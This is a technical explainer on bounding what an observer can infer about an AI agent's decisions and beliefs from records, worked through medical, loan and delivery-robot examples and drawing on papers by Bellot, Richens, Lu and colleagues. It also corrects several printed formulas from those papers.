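L(d) and U(d) are the lowest and highest expected utilities of decision d after the intervention, across all valid models. If the agent has no inputs, P_d(c, z) is the same as P_d(z), so both denominators equal 1 and the formulas reduce to the no-assumption bound from the route app example.

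To see why the condition is sufficient, we can sort the cases by the value Z would have had without the intervention. Where Z would have been z anyway, the intervention changes nothing, and a grounded agent's beliefs about these cases match the records. The records contain no information about the other cases. After the intervention, each of them may or may not fall in context c, and those that do may have any utility from 0 to 1. The expected utility in context c is lowest, at L(d), if they all fall in c with utility 0, and highest, at U(d), if they all fall in c with utility 1. The preference gap between d and d* is therefore at least L(d) − U(d*) in every valid model, so if this number is positive, d* is never the best decision.

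Bellot and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary by constructing a world model with an extra rule. Only when Z has a value that its hidden causes would not have given it, the rule sets the context to c and the utility to 1 if the agent chooses d* and 0 otherwise. Without an intervention, Z always has the value its hidden causes give it, so the rule never applies and the model reproduces the records exactly. (The two-coin model in the opening section, where treatment raised recovery to 3/4, was built the same way.) After the intervention, d* is worth U(d*) in this model and every other decision d is worth L(d). If no L(d) is greater than U(d*), d* is at least as good as every other decision, so the observer cannot rule it out.

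According to a remark after the theorem, replacing "for some d" with "for all d" gives the condition for strong predictability. This needs correcting when there are more than two decisions, because the new condition, read literally, excludes only a decision that is worse than all the others. The agent is strongly predictable if one decision's L is greater than the U of every other decision.

### The medical AI

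In the earlier example, an AI chooses between two treatments. The patients are of five equally common kinds, which differ in hidden ways such as fitness and attitude to health. Blood pressure is either 1 or 0, and a treatment either succeeds (utility 1) or fails (utility 0). The AI has no inputs that distinguish one patient from another.

| Hidden case | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
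|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | 0 | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 4 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails |

Treatment 0 succeeds in cases 3 and 4, or 40% of the time, and treatment 1 succeeds in cases 1, 2 and 4, or 60% of the time. A grounded AI knows these rates and prefers treatment 1. The observer can see how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment, but not which case a patient belongs to.

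Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for cases 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. For cases 2, 3 and 5, the outcome depends on how the treatments would work at a blood pressure these patients never had. Bellot and colleagues give two models that both reproduce the table above but differ on this point. One describes the true environment, and the other is a model the AI might have learned instead.

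| Hidden case, with blood pressure set to 1 | Treatment 0, true model | Treatment 1, true model | Treatment 0, alternative | Treatment 1, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 4 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 5 | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Success rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

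An AI that had learned the true model would choose treatment 1, with a preference gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An AI that had learned the alternative model would choose treatment 0, with a gap of 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The second AI's beliefs about both treatments were correct for the original patients, but it would switch to treatment 0 for the new patients, even though treatment 0 works for only 20% of them and treatment 1 works for 80%.

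Theorem 1 gives the full range of possibilities. Blood pressure was 1 in 40% of the records. Treatment 1 succeeded together with that value in 40% of all cases (cases 1 and 4) and treatment 0 in 20% (case 4 alone). The remaining 60% are unknown for both treatments, so

- the expected utility of treatment 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0
- the expected utility of treatment 0 lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

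The preference gap between treatment 1 and treatment 0 therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The interval includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The alternative model gives a gap of −0.4. The gap is 0.8 in a model where treatment 1 would work for all of cases 2, 3 and 5, and treatment 0 for none of them.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate the lower end by adding the share of cases where blood pressure was 1 and treatment 1 succeeded (0.4) to the share where blood pressure was 1 and treatment 0 failed (0.2), then subtracting 1. This again gives −0.4. This method shows that only records with blood pressure 1 matter, and that they count in favour of treatment 1 if it succeeded or if treatment 0 failed. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which is the upper end with its sign reversed.

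The records narrow the range of possible gaps, which would otherwise run from −1 to 1. The true environment is one of the valid models, so the interval also contains the real difference between the treatments. A doctor trying to determine which treatment is better for patients on the second drug is as uncertain as an observer trying to predict which one the AI will choose.

### When a treatment can be ruled out

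Suppose instead that blood pressure was already 1 for 90% of patients. Of all patients given treatment 1, 80% had that blood pressure and a successful outcome. For treatment 0, the figure was 30%. Only 10% of cases are unknown, so the expected utility is between 0.8 and 0.9 for treatment 1 and between 0.3 and 0.4 for treatment 0. The preference gap is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and at most 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Treatment 1 is better in every valid model, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Because there are only two treatments, the AI is strongly predictable.

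More generally, suppose that blood pressure is 1 for a share p of patients, whichever treatment they receive. Let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of the two treatments among those patients. Then L(1) > U(0) becomes p × s₁ > p × s₀ + 1 − p, which is the same as

s₁ − s₀ > (1 − p) / p.

If p is 0.9, the success rates must differ by more than 0.11. If p is 0.75, they must differ by more than 0.33, and if p is 0.6, by more than 0.67. If p is 0.5 or less, they would have to differ by more than 1, which is impossible. In the original example p was 0.4, so no pattern of successes and failures could have made the AI predictable.

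From these records alone, an observer can rule out an action only if the intervention sets Z to a value it already had in most cases. If Z never took the new value in the records, the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The paper's abstract mentions predicting agents in novel situations where thorough safety testing is impractical, but Theorem 1 cannot rule out any action under an entirely new condition.

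The requirement is stricter still when the agent has inputs. In the example with p = 0.9, suppose the AI can see that a patient belongs to a group that makes up 10% of all patients. Within the group, blood pressure is 1 for nine patients in ten, and both treatments work as well as they do for everyone else. Then P(c, z) is 0.09, and the probability that a patient is in the group, has blood pressure 1 and is treated successfully is 0.08 under treatment 1 and 0.03 under treatment 0. Both denominators are 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, so L(1) = 0.08 / 0.19 ≈ 0.42 and U(0) = 0.13 / 0.19 ≈ 0.68, and the gap could be as low as −0.26. The observer therefore cannot rule out treatment 0 for an AI that recognises this group, although they could for an AI that treats all patients alike.

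The bounds widen because the theorem does not assume that the context stays the same when Z changes. It allows a model in which every patient whose blood pressure the drug alters joins the group, and these patients would then outnumber the group's known members. This cannot happen if the group consists of patients over 60, because the drug does not change anyone's age. If an observer also assumes that the drug cannot change who belongs to the group, the minimum gap returns to 0.4. But if the context is a symptom such as dizziness, the drug may well affect it.

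### Three or more actions

Bellot and colleagues present pairwise elimination as an exact test, meaning that an observer can rule out d* if and only if a single alternative beats it in every valid model. Their definition of weak predictability requires only that d* is not the best decision in any valid model. With two decisions, the two conditions are equivalent. With three or more, d* may lose to one alternative in some models and to another in the rest, so that it is never the best decision even though no single alternative always beats it.

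Suppose doctors can treat an infection with drug A, B or C, and the infection comes in two strains. Drug A cures half of all patients, whichever strain they have. Drug B cures everyone with strain 1 and 20% of those with strain 2, and drug C does the reverse. The observer does not know what share r of the patients the agent believes to have strain 1. In the agent's model, the drugs are then worth

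- A: 0.5
- B: 0.2 + 0.8r
- C: 1 − 0.8r.

The values of B and C add up to 1.2 for every r, so at least one of them is always worth 0.6 or more, and A is never the best choice. But pairwise comparison does not rule out A, because neither B nor C beats it for every r. B is worth only 0.2 when r is 0, and C is worth only 0.2 when r is 1, which is less than A in both cases. The agent is weakly predictable by the definition, but the pairwise rule does not show this.

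Pairwise comparison is exact when a single valid model can give the decision being tested its highest value and all its rivals their lowest. This holds in the setting of Theorem 1 because the extra rule in the proof can assign any utility to each decision separately, so the theorem holds for any number of decisions. In the drug example, however, no model can make B and C both worth 0.2, because the same unknown r determines both. Assumptions about how the world works often link utilities in this way. The pairwise rule then errs on the safe side, since it may keep an action the agent would never take but won't exclude one it might take.

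Decision theorists who study imprecise probabilities, meaning sets of probability distributions used in place of a single one, know this distinction well. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several criteria on a bet about a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. There are six options:

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Range of expected payoff |
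|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

The crudest criterion, interval dominance, compares the ranges in the last column. It excludes only option 4, whose highest expected payoff is lower than the certain 2.35 from option 5. Pairwise comparison, which Troffaes calls maximality, also excludes option 6. Options 1 and 6 depend on the same coin, and option 1 is better by at least 0.02 at every allowed probability, even though their ranges overlap almost completely. The strictest criterion, E-admissibility, keeps only options that are best for at least one allowed probability. It also excludes option 5, so the possible actions for an agent that maximises expected utility are options 1, 2 and 3.

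The inequality in Theorem 1 is a case of interval dominance, since it compares L(d) with U(d*). This comparison loses no information in the theorem's setting, again because a single model can reach both extremes. But once an observer adds assumptions that link the values of different actions, comparing their separate intervals can miss that one action always has a higher value than another, as it does for options 1 and 6. The observer should then bound the difference between the two values directly.

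The criteria also differ in how much computation they need. For n actions, Troffaes counts 2n optimisations for interval dominance, n² − n for pairwise comparison and n for E-admissibility, where each optimisation is a linear program. With ten actions, that is 20, 90 and 10. The programs for E-admissibility have more constraints, because each one searches for a single probability distribution under which the action does at least as well as every rival. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests running pairwise comparison first and solving this larger program only for the actions that survive. For causal models, the search may be a polynomial program instead of a linear one.

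Counting random mixtures of actions as rivals also finds the missed exclusions. Choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats option 5. Flipping a fair coin between drugs B and C is worth 0.6 in every model, which beats drug A. Troffaes shows that once all such mixtures are included, pairwise comparison and E-admissibility rule out the same actions. His result applies when any mixture of two allowed probability distributions is also allowed. Some causal assumptions, such as the independence of two hidden causes, violate this condition.

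The extra exclusions from E-admissibility depend on the agent having one definite world model. Suppose the agent is itself unsure of the coin's bias and chooses the option with the best worst case. It will take option 5, which guarantees 2.35, and by the same reasoning it will take drug A. E-admissibility rules out both. Troffaes proves that the choices of such a cautious agent always survive pairwise comparison. An observer who doesn't know whether an agent maximises expected utility or guards against the worst case can rely on the pairwise rule alone, which excludes only actions that neither kind of agent would take.

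## How more data and stronger assumptions narrow the set

The preference gap in the medical example could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so both treatments were possible. To narrow this interval, the observer has to rule out some of the valid models, using more records or more assumptions.

Medical researchers narrow bounds on a drug's effect in the same way, but when the goal is to predict an AI's behaviour, new information helps only if it also constrains what the AI believes, because the models being considered are ones the AI might be acting on. If a hospital runs a trial of the second drug and the AI never learns the results, the doctors find out which treatment is better but not which one the AI will choose.

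### Observation in several environments

Suppose the new patients will take two extra drugs, one that sets blood pressure to 1 and one that sets cholesterol to 1. Neither drug affects the other variable. In the ordinary records, half the patients have blood pressure 1, half have cholesterol 1, and a quarter have both. Among patients with both values at 1, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 always fails. Theorem 1 can use only this quarter of the records. Under its bounds, treatment 1 is worth at least 0.25 and treatment 0 at most 0.75, so the preference gap could be as low as −0.5.

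Suppose the AI has also worked in a clinic where similar patients all took the blood pressure drug alone, and is grounded there too. Half of the clinic's patients have both values at 1, and the treatments work for them as before. Treatment 1 is then worth at least 0.5 and treatment 0 at most 0.5, which raises the minimum gap between them to 0.

Theorem 2 of Bellot and colleagues extends this to any number of environments, provided that each one set some of the variables in the new intervention to the same values. For environment i, let Lᵢ(d) and Uᵢ(d) be the ends given by Theorem 1's formulas when Z contains only the variables that this environment left alone. The observer can rule out d* if some other decision d satisfies

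max Lᵢ(d) > min Uⱼ(d*),

where the maximum and minimum run over all the environments. The two ends may come from different places, for example one clinic where treatment 1 often succeeded and another where treatment 0 often failed. An extra environment never widens the bounds, because a patient who had both values at 1 in the ordinary records would also have them in the clinic.

If the intervention sets only one variable, as in the original medical example, Theorem 2 adds nothing unless the observer has records of that same intervention. With those records, the observer can compute the AI's choice directly and needs no bounds.

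According to Theorem 2, the observer can rule out an action if and only if the condition holds, but the proof covers the "only if" part for just two environments. With three, the observer can sometimes rule out an action even though the condition fails. Suppose a second clinic gave patients only the cholesterol drug, and its results look the same as the first clinic's. Each clinic alone gives a minimum gap of 0, so Theorem 2 does not exclude treatment 0. But the first clinic's data show how people whose cholesterol was already 1 respond when both values are 1, and the second clinic's data show the same for people whose blood pressure was already 1. In the ordinary records, a quarter of all patients belong to both groups, so together the groups cover 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75 of the population. Treatment 1 is therefore worth at least 0.75 and treatment 0 at most 0.25, so the gap is at least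 0.5 and the observer can rule out treatment 0. Without the ordinary records, the two groups might consist of the same people, and the minimum gap would be 0.

### When only the fact of a change is known

An observer often knows that something about a variable will change, but not what. Theorem 3 covers the extreme case, in which the AI learns that the mechanism behind one or more variables has changed, but neither the AI nor the observer knows how. The observer then cannot rule out any action in any context. Whatever the records contain, the preference gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

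In the medical example, the AI might believe that the change reverses every patient's blood pressure, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Every patient would then have a different blood pressure from the one in the records, so the records don't show how the treatments would work for them. In one valid model, treatment 1 now succeeds for everybody and treatment 0 for nobody, while another valid model has the reverse. Bellot and colleagues use a similar construction, based on response types, to prove the result for two-valued variables.

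Neither the records nor grounding excludes a complete reversal, though one may seem far-fetched. The same argument applies to variables that seem irrelevant, such as the colour of the hospital's forms, because the framework doesn't assume that they have no effect on the outcome. To predict anything after an unspecified change, an observer has to add an assumption about what the change can do.

### Knowing the new distribution of circumstances

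Hospitals usually know something about their patients before they deploy a system. In another of Bellot and colleagues' examples, the developers trained the medical AI mostly on young patients and are considering using it for older ones. Blood pressure was 1 for 40% of the original patients and is 1 for 90% of the new ones. Both the AI and the observer have these figures, but neither has information about what causes the difference. The AI is now given each patient's blood pressure, and the observer wants to predict what it will do when the value is 1.

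The gap between the treatments depends on which patients are in the 90% with blood pressure 1 after the change. Cases 1 and 4, which make up 40% of patients, had blood pressure 1 in the records. Up to 10% of patients could have lost that value in the change, and the other 60% are newcomers whose responses the records don't show. Treatment 1 does worst relative to treatment 0 if the patients who lost the value are from case 1, where only treatment 1 worked, and if treatment 1 fails for all the newcomers while treatment 0 succeeds. Treatment 1 then succeeds for 30% of all patients and treatment 0 for 80%, so the gap among those with blood pressure 1 is (0.3 − 0.8) / 0.9, or about −0.56.

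Theorem 4 gives a general lower limit of this kind for any shift in variables that the AI sees. Let c be the context, and z the part of it affected by the shift. Let P(c) and P(z) be how often these values occurred in the records, and P_σ(c) how often the context occurs after the shift. With S(d) = P(c) × E_d[Y | c], the limit is

Δ(d > d*) ≥ 1 − (2 + S(d*) − S(d) − 2P(z) + P(c)) / P_σ(c).

In the example, P(c) and P(z) are both 0.4, S(1) is 0.4 and S(0) is 0.2. The formula gives 1 − 1.4/0.9 ≈ −0.56 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 1 − 1.8/0.9 = −1 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. The observer cannot rule out either treatment.

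The formula in the preprint's main text has the signs of P(c) and 2P(z) reversed. That version would give a minimum gap of −1.44 in the example, which is impossible because gaps cannot go below −1. The proof in the appendix has the correct signs, and the appendix's calculation for this example agrees with the formula above.

The limit is valid but not always sharp, as Bellot and colleagues point out. In their example, counting patients gives −0.89 for treatment 0 over treatment 1, while the theorem gives −1. At worst, treatment 0 succeeds for 10% of all patients and treatment 1 for 90%. The theorem's calculation allows a success rate of 100% for treatment 1, although only 90% of patients have the blood pressure in question.

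Theorem 4 sometimes lets the observer rule out an action. In the earlier variation where 90% of the recorded patients had blood pressure 1, the minimum gap is 1 − 0.6/p, where p is the new share of patients with blood pressure 1, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 if p is above 0.6.

The new distribution alone does little to narrow the set if the value was uncommon in the records. In the original example, suppose the AI learns that the mechanism behind blood pressure has changed but that the share of patients with blood pressure 1 is still 40%. All of those patients could be new to that group, so the gap could still be −1. The theorem also assumes that the shift affects only blood pressure and its consequences. Older patients probably differ from younger ones in other ways that affect how well a treatment works, in which case the bound would not apply.

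### Causal structure

The intervals so far are wide because a hidden cause may influence both blood pressure and the outcome. Patients whose blood pressure was already 1 might therefore have different outcomes from patients whose blood pressure is set to 1 by a drug.

Suppose the AI believes that there is no such hidden cause. If the drug changes a patient's blood pressure, the AI then expects that patient to respond like patients who already had the new value. In the records, treatment 1 succeeded for all patients with blood pressure 1, and treatment 0 succeeded for half of them. The preference gap is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This one assumption replaces the interval between −0.4 and 0.8 with a single value, so the observer can predict that the AI will choose treatment 1.

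This belief is false in the example's true environment, where the patient's hidden kind affects both blood pressure and outcome and the real gap is 0.6. But it fits all the records, so a grounded AI could hold it. An observer who adds a causal assumption to predict an agent therefore needs evidence that the agent believes the assumption, not just that it is true.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, in which blood pressure and the outcome share no hidden cause among patients with the same value of some recorded variable W. For example, W might be whether a patient has kidney damage. In symbols,

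P_d(y | do(z), w) = P_d(y | z, w).

The expected utility of a treatment is then a weighted average of its success rates in the two groups, both measured among patients with blood pressure 1. The observer knows the success rates but not the weights, because the second drug may change who has kidney damage.

Suppose half of the patients with blood pressure 1 have kidney damage. As before, treatment 1 succeeds for all patients with blood pressure 1, so its value is exactly 1 whatever the drug does to people's kidneys. Treatment 0 succeeds for 25% of those with damage and 75% of those without, which averages to the same 50%. It succeeds for half of the 40% of patients who already had blood pressure 1, which is 20% of all patients. For the remaining 60%, its success rate is between 25% (if they all end up with damage) and 75% (if none do). Its value therefore lies between 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35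 and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65.

The preference gap lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. The bounds narrow because the patients with unknown responses now have one of two success rates found in the records, whereas before they could all succeed or all fail. If the AI also believed that the drug had no effect on kidney damage, the weights would be known and the gap would again be a single value.

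Much of the gain in this example arises because treatment 1 succeeded for every patient with blood pressure 1. When both treatments' success rates depend on W, the same unknown weights may appear in both values, so the observer should again bound the difference between the values directly.

### Carrying bounds from one environment to another

An assumption about which mechanisms stay the same can also make up for not knowing how a shift works. Suppose the medical AI doesn't see blood pressure and moves to a hospital where the mechanism that determines blood pressure has changed in an unknown way. By Theorem 3, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. That range can narrow if the AI believes that blood pressure and outcome share no hidden cause in either hospital, and that each treatment works equally well in both hospitals for patients with the same blood pressure.

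In the records, both treatments succeeded for one in three patients with blood pressure 0. Among patients with blood pressure 1, treatment 1 had an advantage of 0.5. If a share p of the new hospital's patients have blood pressure 1, treatment 1's overall advantage there is 0.5 × p. Even if the observer and the AI know nothing about p, this advantage lies between 0 and 0.5, so treatment 0 can never be better, and the two are equal only if nobody has blood pressure 1. If p is 0.9, as it is for the older patients, the advantage is exactly 0.45.

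The theory of transportability studies when findings from some environments determine the answer in another. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) bounds the answer when the findings don't determine it. The analyst draws a causal diagram and states which mechanisms may differ between environments. The other mechanisms must then have the same response types, in the same proportions, in every environment. Each shared mechanism adds equations to the program that finds the bounds, so data from one hospital can narrow the bounds for another even if the two differ in several ways.

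Bellot and colleagues use a model construction from this work to prove their Theorem 3. They suggest that bounds based on a causal diagram could also improve predictions of AI decisions, but they don't develop such a method. It would again require knowing which mechanisms the agent itself believes are unchanged.

### Beliefs about fairness

An observer might also want to know whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition from Matt Kusner and co-authors (2017), called counterfactual fairness, which compares a person's actual outcome with the one they would have had as a member of another group. Let Z be a protected attribute, such as sex or race, with values z₀ and z₁. For decision d and other inputs c, the fairness gap is

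Υ(d, c) = E[Y_{d, z₁} | z₀, c] − E[Y_d | z₀, c].

The first term is the average utility that people in group z₀ would have had if they had belonged to group z₁. The second is their average utility as things are. Both come from the AI's world model, and Bellot and colleagues say the AI "intends" to be fair if the difference between them is zero for every decision and context.

Grounding fixes the second term at its value in the records. But no record shows a member of group z₀ as a member of group z₁, so the first term can be anything from 0 to 1. Theorem 5 states the result:

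−E_d[Y | z₀, c] ≤ Υ(d, c) ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z₀, c].

Suppose a bank's AI approves loans, and approved applicants from group z₀ have an average utility of 0.7. The fairness gap then lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The interval always has width 1 and includes zero, so the observer can never show that the AI believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

The theorem holds the decision fixed, so auditors can still detect unequal treatment. If the AI accepts applicants from one group and rejects otherwise identical applicants from another, auditors can see this directly in its behaviour. But they cannot determine from its behaviour how the AI thinks the same decision would have turned out for the same people if they had belonged to another group.

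In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues measure direct discrimination as the effect on utility of changing the protected attribute while holding the decision and all other inputs fixed. In practice, behaviour constrains this gap no more than the counterfactual one, although they present only this one as something behaviour can constrain. The interval in their Theorem 9 always includes zero and has width 2 − P(c), where P(c) is how often the context c occurs. The width is never less than 1, and for an AI with many inputs it is close to 2, the full range, because any particular context is rare.

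Causal assumptions help here as they did with blood pressure. Suppose the AI believes that group membership does not affect the other inputs and shares no hidden cause with the outcome among people with the same inputs. The counterfactual gap is then the difference between the two groups' average utilities in the records. If approved applicants from group z₁ with the same details average 0.75, the AI believes the gap is 0.05.

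### Beliefs about harm

We can infer somewhat more about harm from behaviour. Under the counterfactual definition that Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms someone who would have been better off without it. When the outcome is either success or failure, the expected harm of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 is the share of patients for whom treatment 1 fails but treatment 0 would have succeeded.

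Let s₁ and s₀ be the two success rates, and h the harm of treatment 1. The patients it harms all belong to the group for whom treatment 0 works, so h is at most s₀. They also belong to the group for whom treatment 1 fails, so h is at most 1 − s₁. If treatment 0 works for more people than treatment 1, at least the difference must be harmed. Together, these give

max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ h ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁).

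The bounds are sharp because no patient receives both treatments, so the records don't show how many patients would succeed under both. In the original medical example, s₁ is 0.6 and s₀ is 0.4, so a grounded AI believes that treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40% of patients. In the true environment, it harms only the patients in case 3, who make up 20%.

Theorem 6 in the preprint gives a different formula:

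max(0, s₁ + s₀ − 1) ≤ h ≤ min(s₁, s₀).

The printed formula gives bounds on the share of patients for whom both treatments succeed. If both treatments always worked, it would put the harm at 1, although nobody would be harmed. The proof defines harm correctly, as treatment 0 succeeding where treatment 1 fails, but then substitutes the bounds for joint success. The mistake doesn't show in the medical example, because the correct formula and the printed one both give 0 to 0.4. If the treatments swap roles, the correct bounds on the harm of treatment 0 compared with treatment 1 are 0.2 to 0.6, but the printed formula still gives 0 to 0.4. The correction doesn't affect Bellot and colleagues' broader claim that behaviour constrains an AI's beliefs about harm.

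The upper bound is useful when a decision rarely fails. If treatment 1 succeeds for 95% of patients, the AI cannot believe that the treatment harms more than 5%. The lower bound is less useful for the decisions an AI makes. In the environment where it is grounded, an AI that maximises the same outcome chooses the treatment with the highest success rate. For that treatment, s₀ − s₁ is never positive, so the lower bound is always zero and the observer can never show from the AI's behaviour there that it believes its choice harms anyone.

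Recording more about the patients can narrow the interval. Suppose a blood test before treatment separates cases 3 and 4 from the rest, and the AI is grounded in these results as well. In cases 3 and 4, treatment 0 always succeeds and treatment 1 succeeds half the time, so treatment 1 harms half of this group. In the other cases, treatment 0 never succeeds, so treatment 1 cannot harm anyone. Since cases 3 and 4 make up 40% of patients, the AI must believe that treatment 1 harms exactly 20% of all patients.

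## Recovering an agent's world model from its choices

In the examples so far, the observer watches an agent pursue a single goal. An observer who can also choose the goals can learn much more, because the agent's choices between well-designed tasks depend on how likely it thinks particular events are. Richens and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that estimates an agent's world model from its choices alone. This reverses the more familiar problem of inferring an agent's goals from its beliefs.

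The world model here is a table of transition probabilities. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. Richens and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and never chooses at random.

### Either-or goals

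Consider a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. One of its actions is to push a heavy door, which opens 70% of the time. The observer knows neither this number nor what the robot believes about the door, and gives the robot a task that it can complete in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- raise its right arm now, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

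The arm the robot raises shows what it predicts about the door. The observer only needs to see which arm goes up, and can then cancel the task and set another with a different k.

When k is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a robot that knows this raises its right arm. When k is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot raises its left arm. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates the door's probability of opening as 7/10 = 0.7. (The printed algorithm subtracts half an attempt before dividing, but the proof of the general error bound uses the plain ratio.) An agent that always takes the better bet switches at the median number of openings, which is within one of the average.

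The estimate isn't always exact, because such a robot would also switch at 7 for any other probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. This interval is the identified set for the door, given the robot's answers about ten pushes, and asking about more pushes narrows it.

The robot's chance of success in these bets depends only on how often the door opens, because the task has no time limit and the robot can always get back to the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state fills in the whole table.

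Because the algorithm uses only an agent's choices, an auditor can apply it to a system whose internal workings are secret. Other researchers look for world models in a neural network's activations. This requires access to the network, but it may reveal knowledge that an agent fails to use because it plans badly.

### How accurate the estimate is

To allow for the mistakes real agents make, Richens and colleagues say that an agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A goal's depth is the number of steps it lists in sequence. A bet on 25 pushes has depth 51, with one step for the arm, one for each push and one for each result.

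Their Theorem 1 states that if this holds for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if the agent never falls short. If its failure rate is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/25) ≈ 0.14. Other probabilities give smaller bounds, because P(1 − P) is largest at 0.5. Halving the bound takes about four times as many repetitions.

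Even a failure rate of 0.5 reduces accuracy only slightly. The robot may then take the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With ten pushes and k = 5, the door has a 15% chance of opening at most five times and an 85% chance of opening more often, so the robot still has to raise its right arm. When k is 8, these probabilities are reversed, so the robot can no longer raise its right arm. The switch must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

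The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. A door that opens on less than about 2.7% of pushes will more likely than not stay shut for all 25 pushes, so even a perfect agent always bets on the lower number and the estimate is zero. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without knowing whether an accident happens once in fifty attempts or once in a million.

In the theorem, P is the true probability, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible performance in the real environment. Someone predicting the agent needs to know its beliefs instead. Richens and colleagues point out that the same algorithm and bound apply to beliefs if δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best performance possible under its own world model. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens 40% of the time would switch at 4, and the observer would learn its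 belief. This version requires the agent's choices to be reasonably consistent with one world model, but it doesn't require the agent to be grounded.

### Tests on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors were as follows.

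| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond depth 50, longer goals hardly reduced the error, but more training did. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and a frequency based on 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

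Every agent failed completely on some of the goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The algorithm still worked because the agents did well on average. But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned from the random walks. The algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that choices can be enough to recover an agent's model. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model have a world model that could be recovered.

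### Choices about immediate outcomes

Suppose the observer sets only goals that are met or missed at the next step, such as being in the storeroom. If the robot pushes the door instead of trying the side passage, its world model must give the door at least as high a chance of getting the robot there. The choice doesn't show whether both chances are close to one or close to zero.

Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that this problem is general. An observer who knows every choice a perfect agent would make on such goals may be able to rank the actions, but each transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so this world fits whatever the agent chose, and the probability of reaching the storeroom can have any value.

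Either-or goals avoid this because the robot's first action only shows which of two outcomes it is betting on. Both outcomes depend on the same door, so the robot has to compare the chance that the door opens with the chance that it doesn't. Even a bet on one push shows whether the robot thinks the door is more likely to open than not.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming one failure rate for all goals. They prove that an imperfect agent cannot stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 if goals can be arbitrarily long. An agent that does 90% as well as possible on a task does only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% as well as possible at completing it seven times in a row, and less than 10% at completing it 22 times. The objection applies more to how Richens and colleagues state their theorem than to its proof, which requires the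 agent to be competent only on the bets the algorithm uses.

Lu and colleagues instead examine each transition separately. In their bets, the agent chooses between exactly r successes in n attempts and exactly r + 1. For an agent that never falls short, nine attempts divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts, and the point where the agent switches shows which part contains the probability. The estimate is the middle of that part, so it is off by at most 0.05. For failure rates below 0.5, the general bound is

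|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

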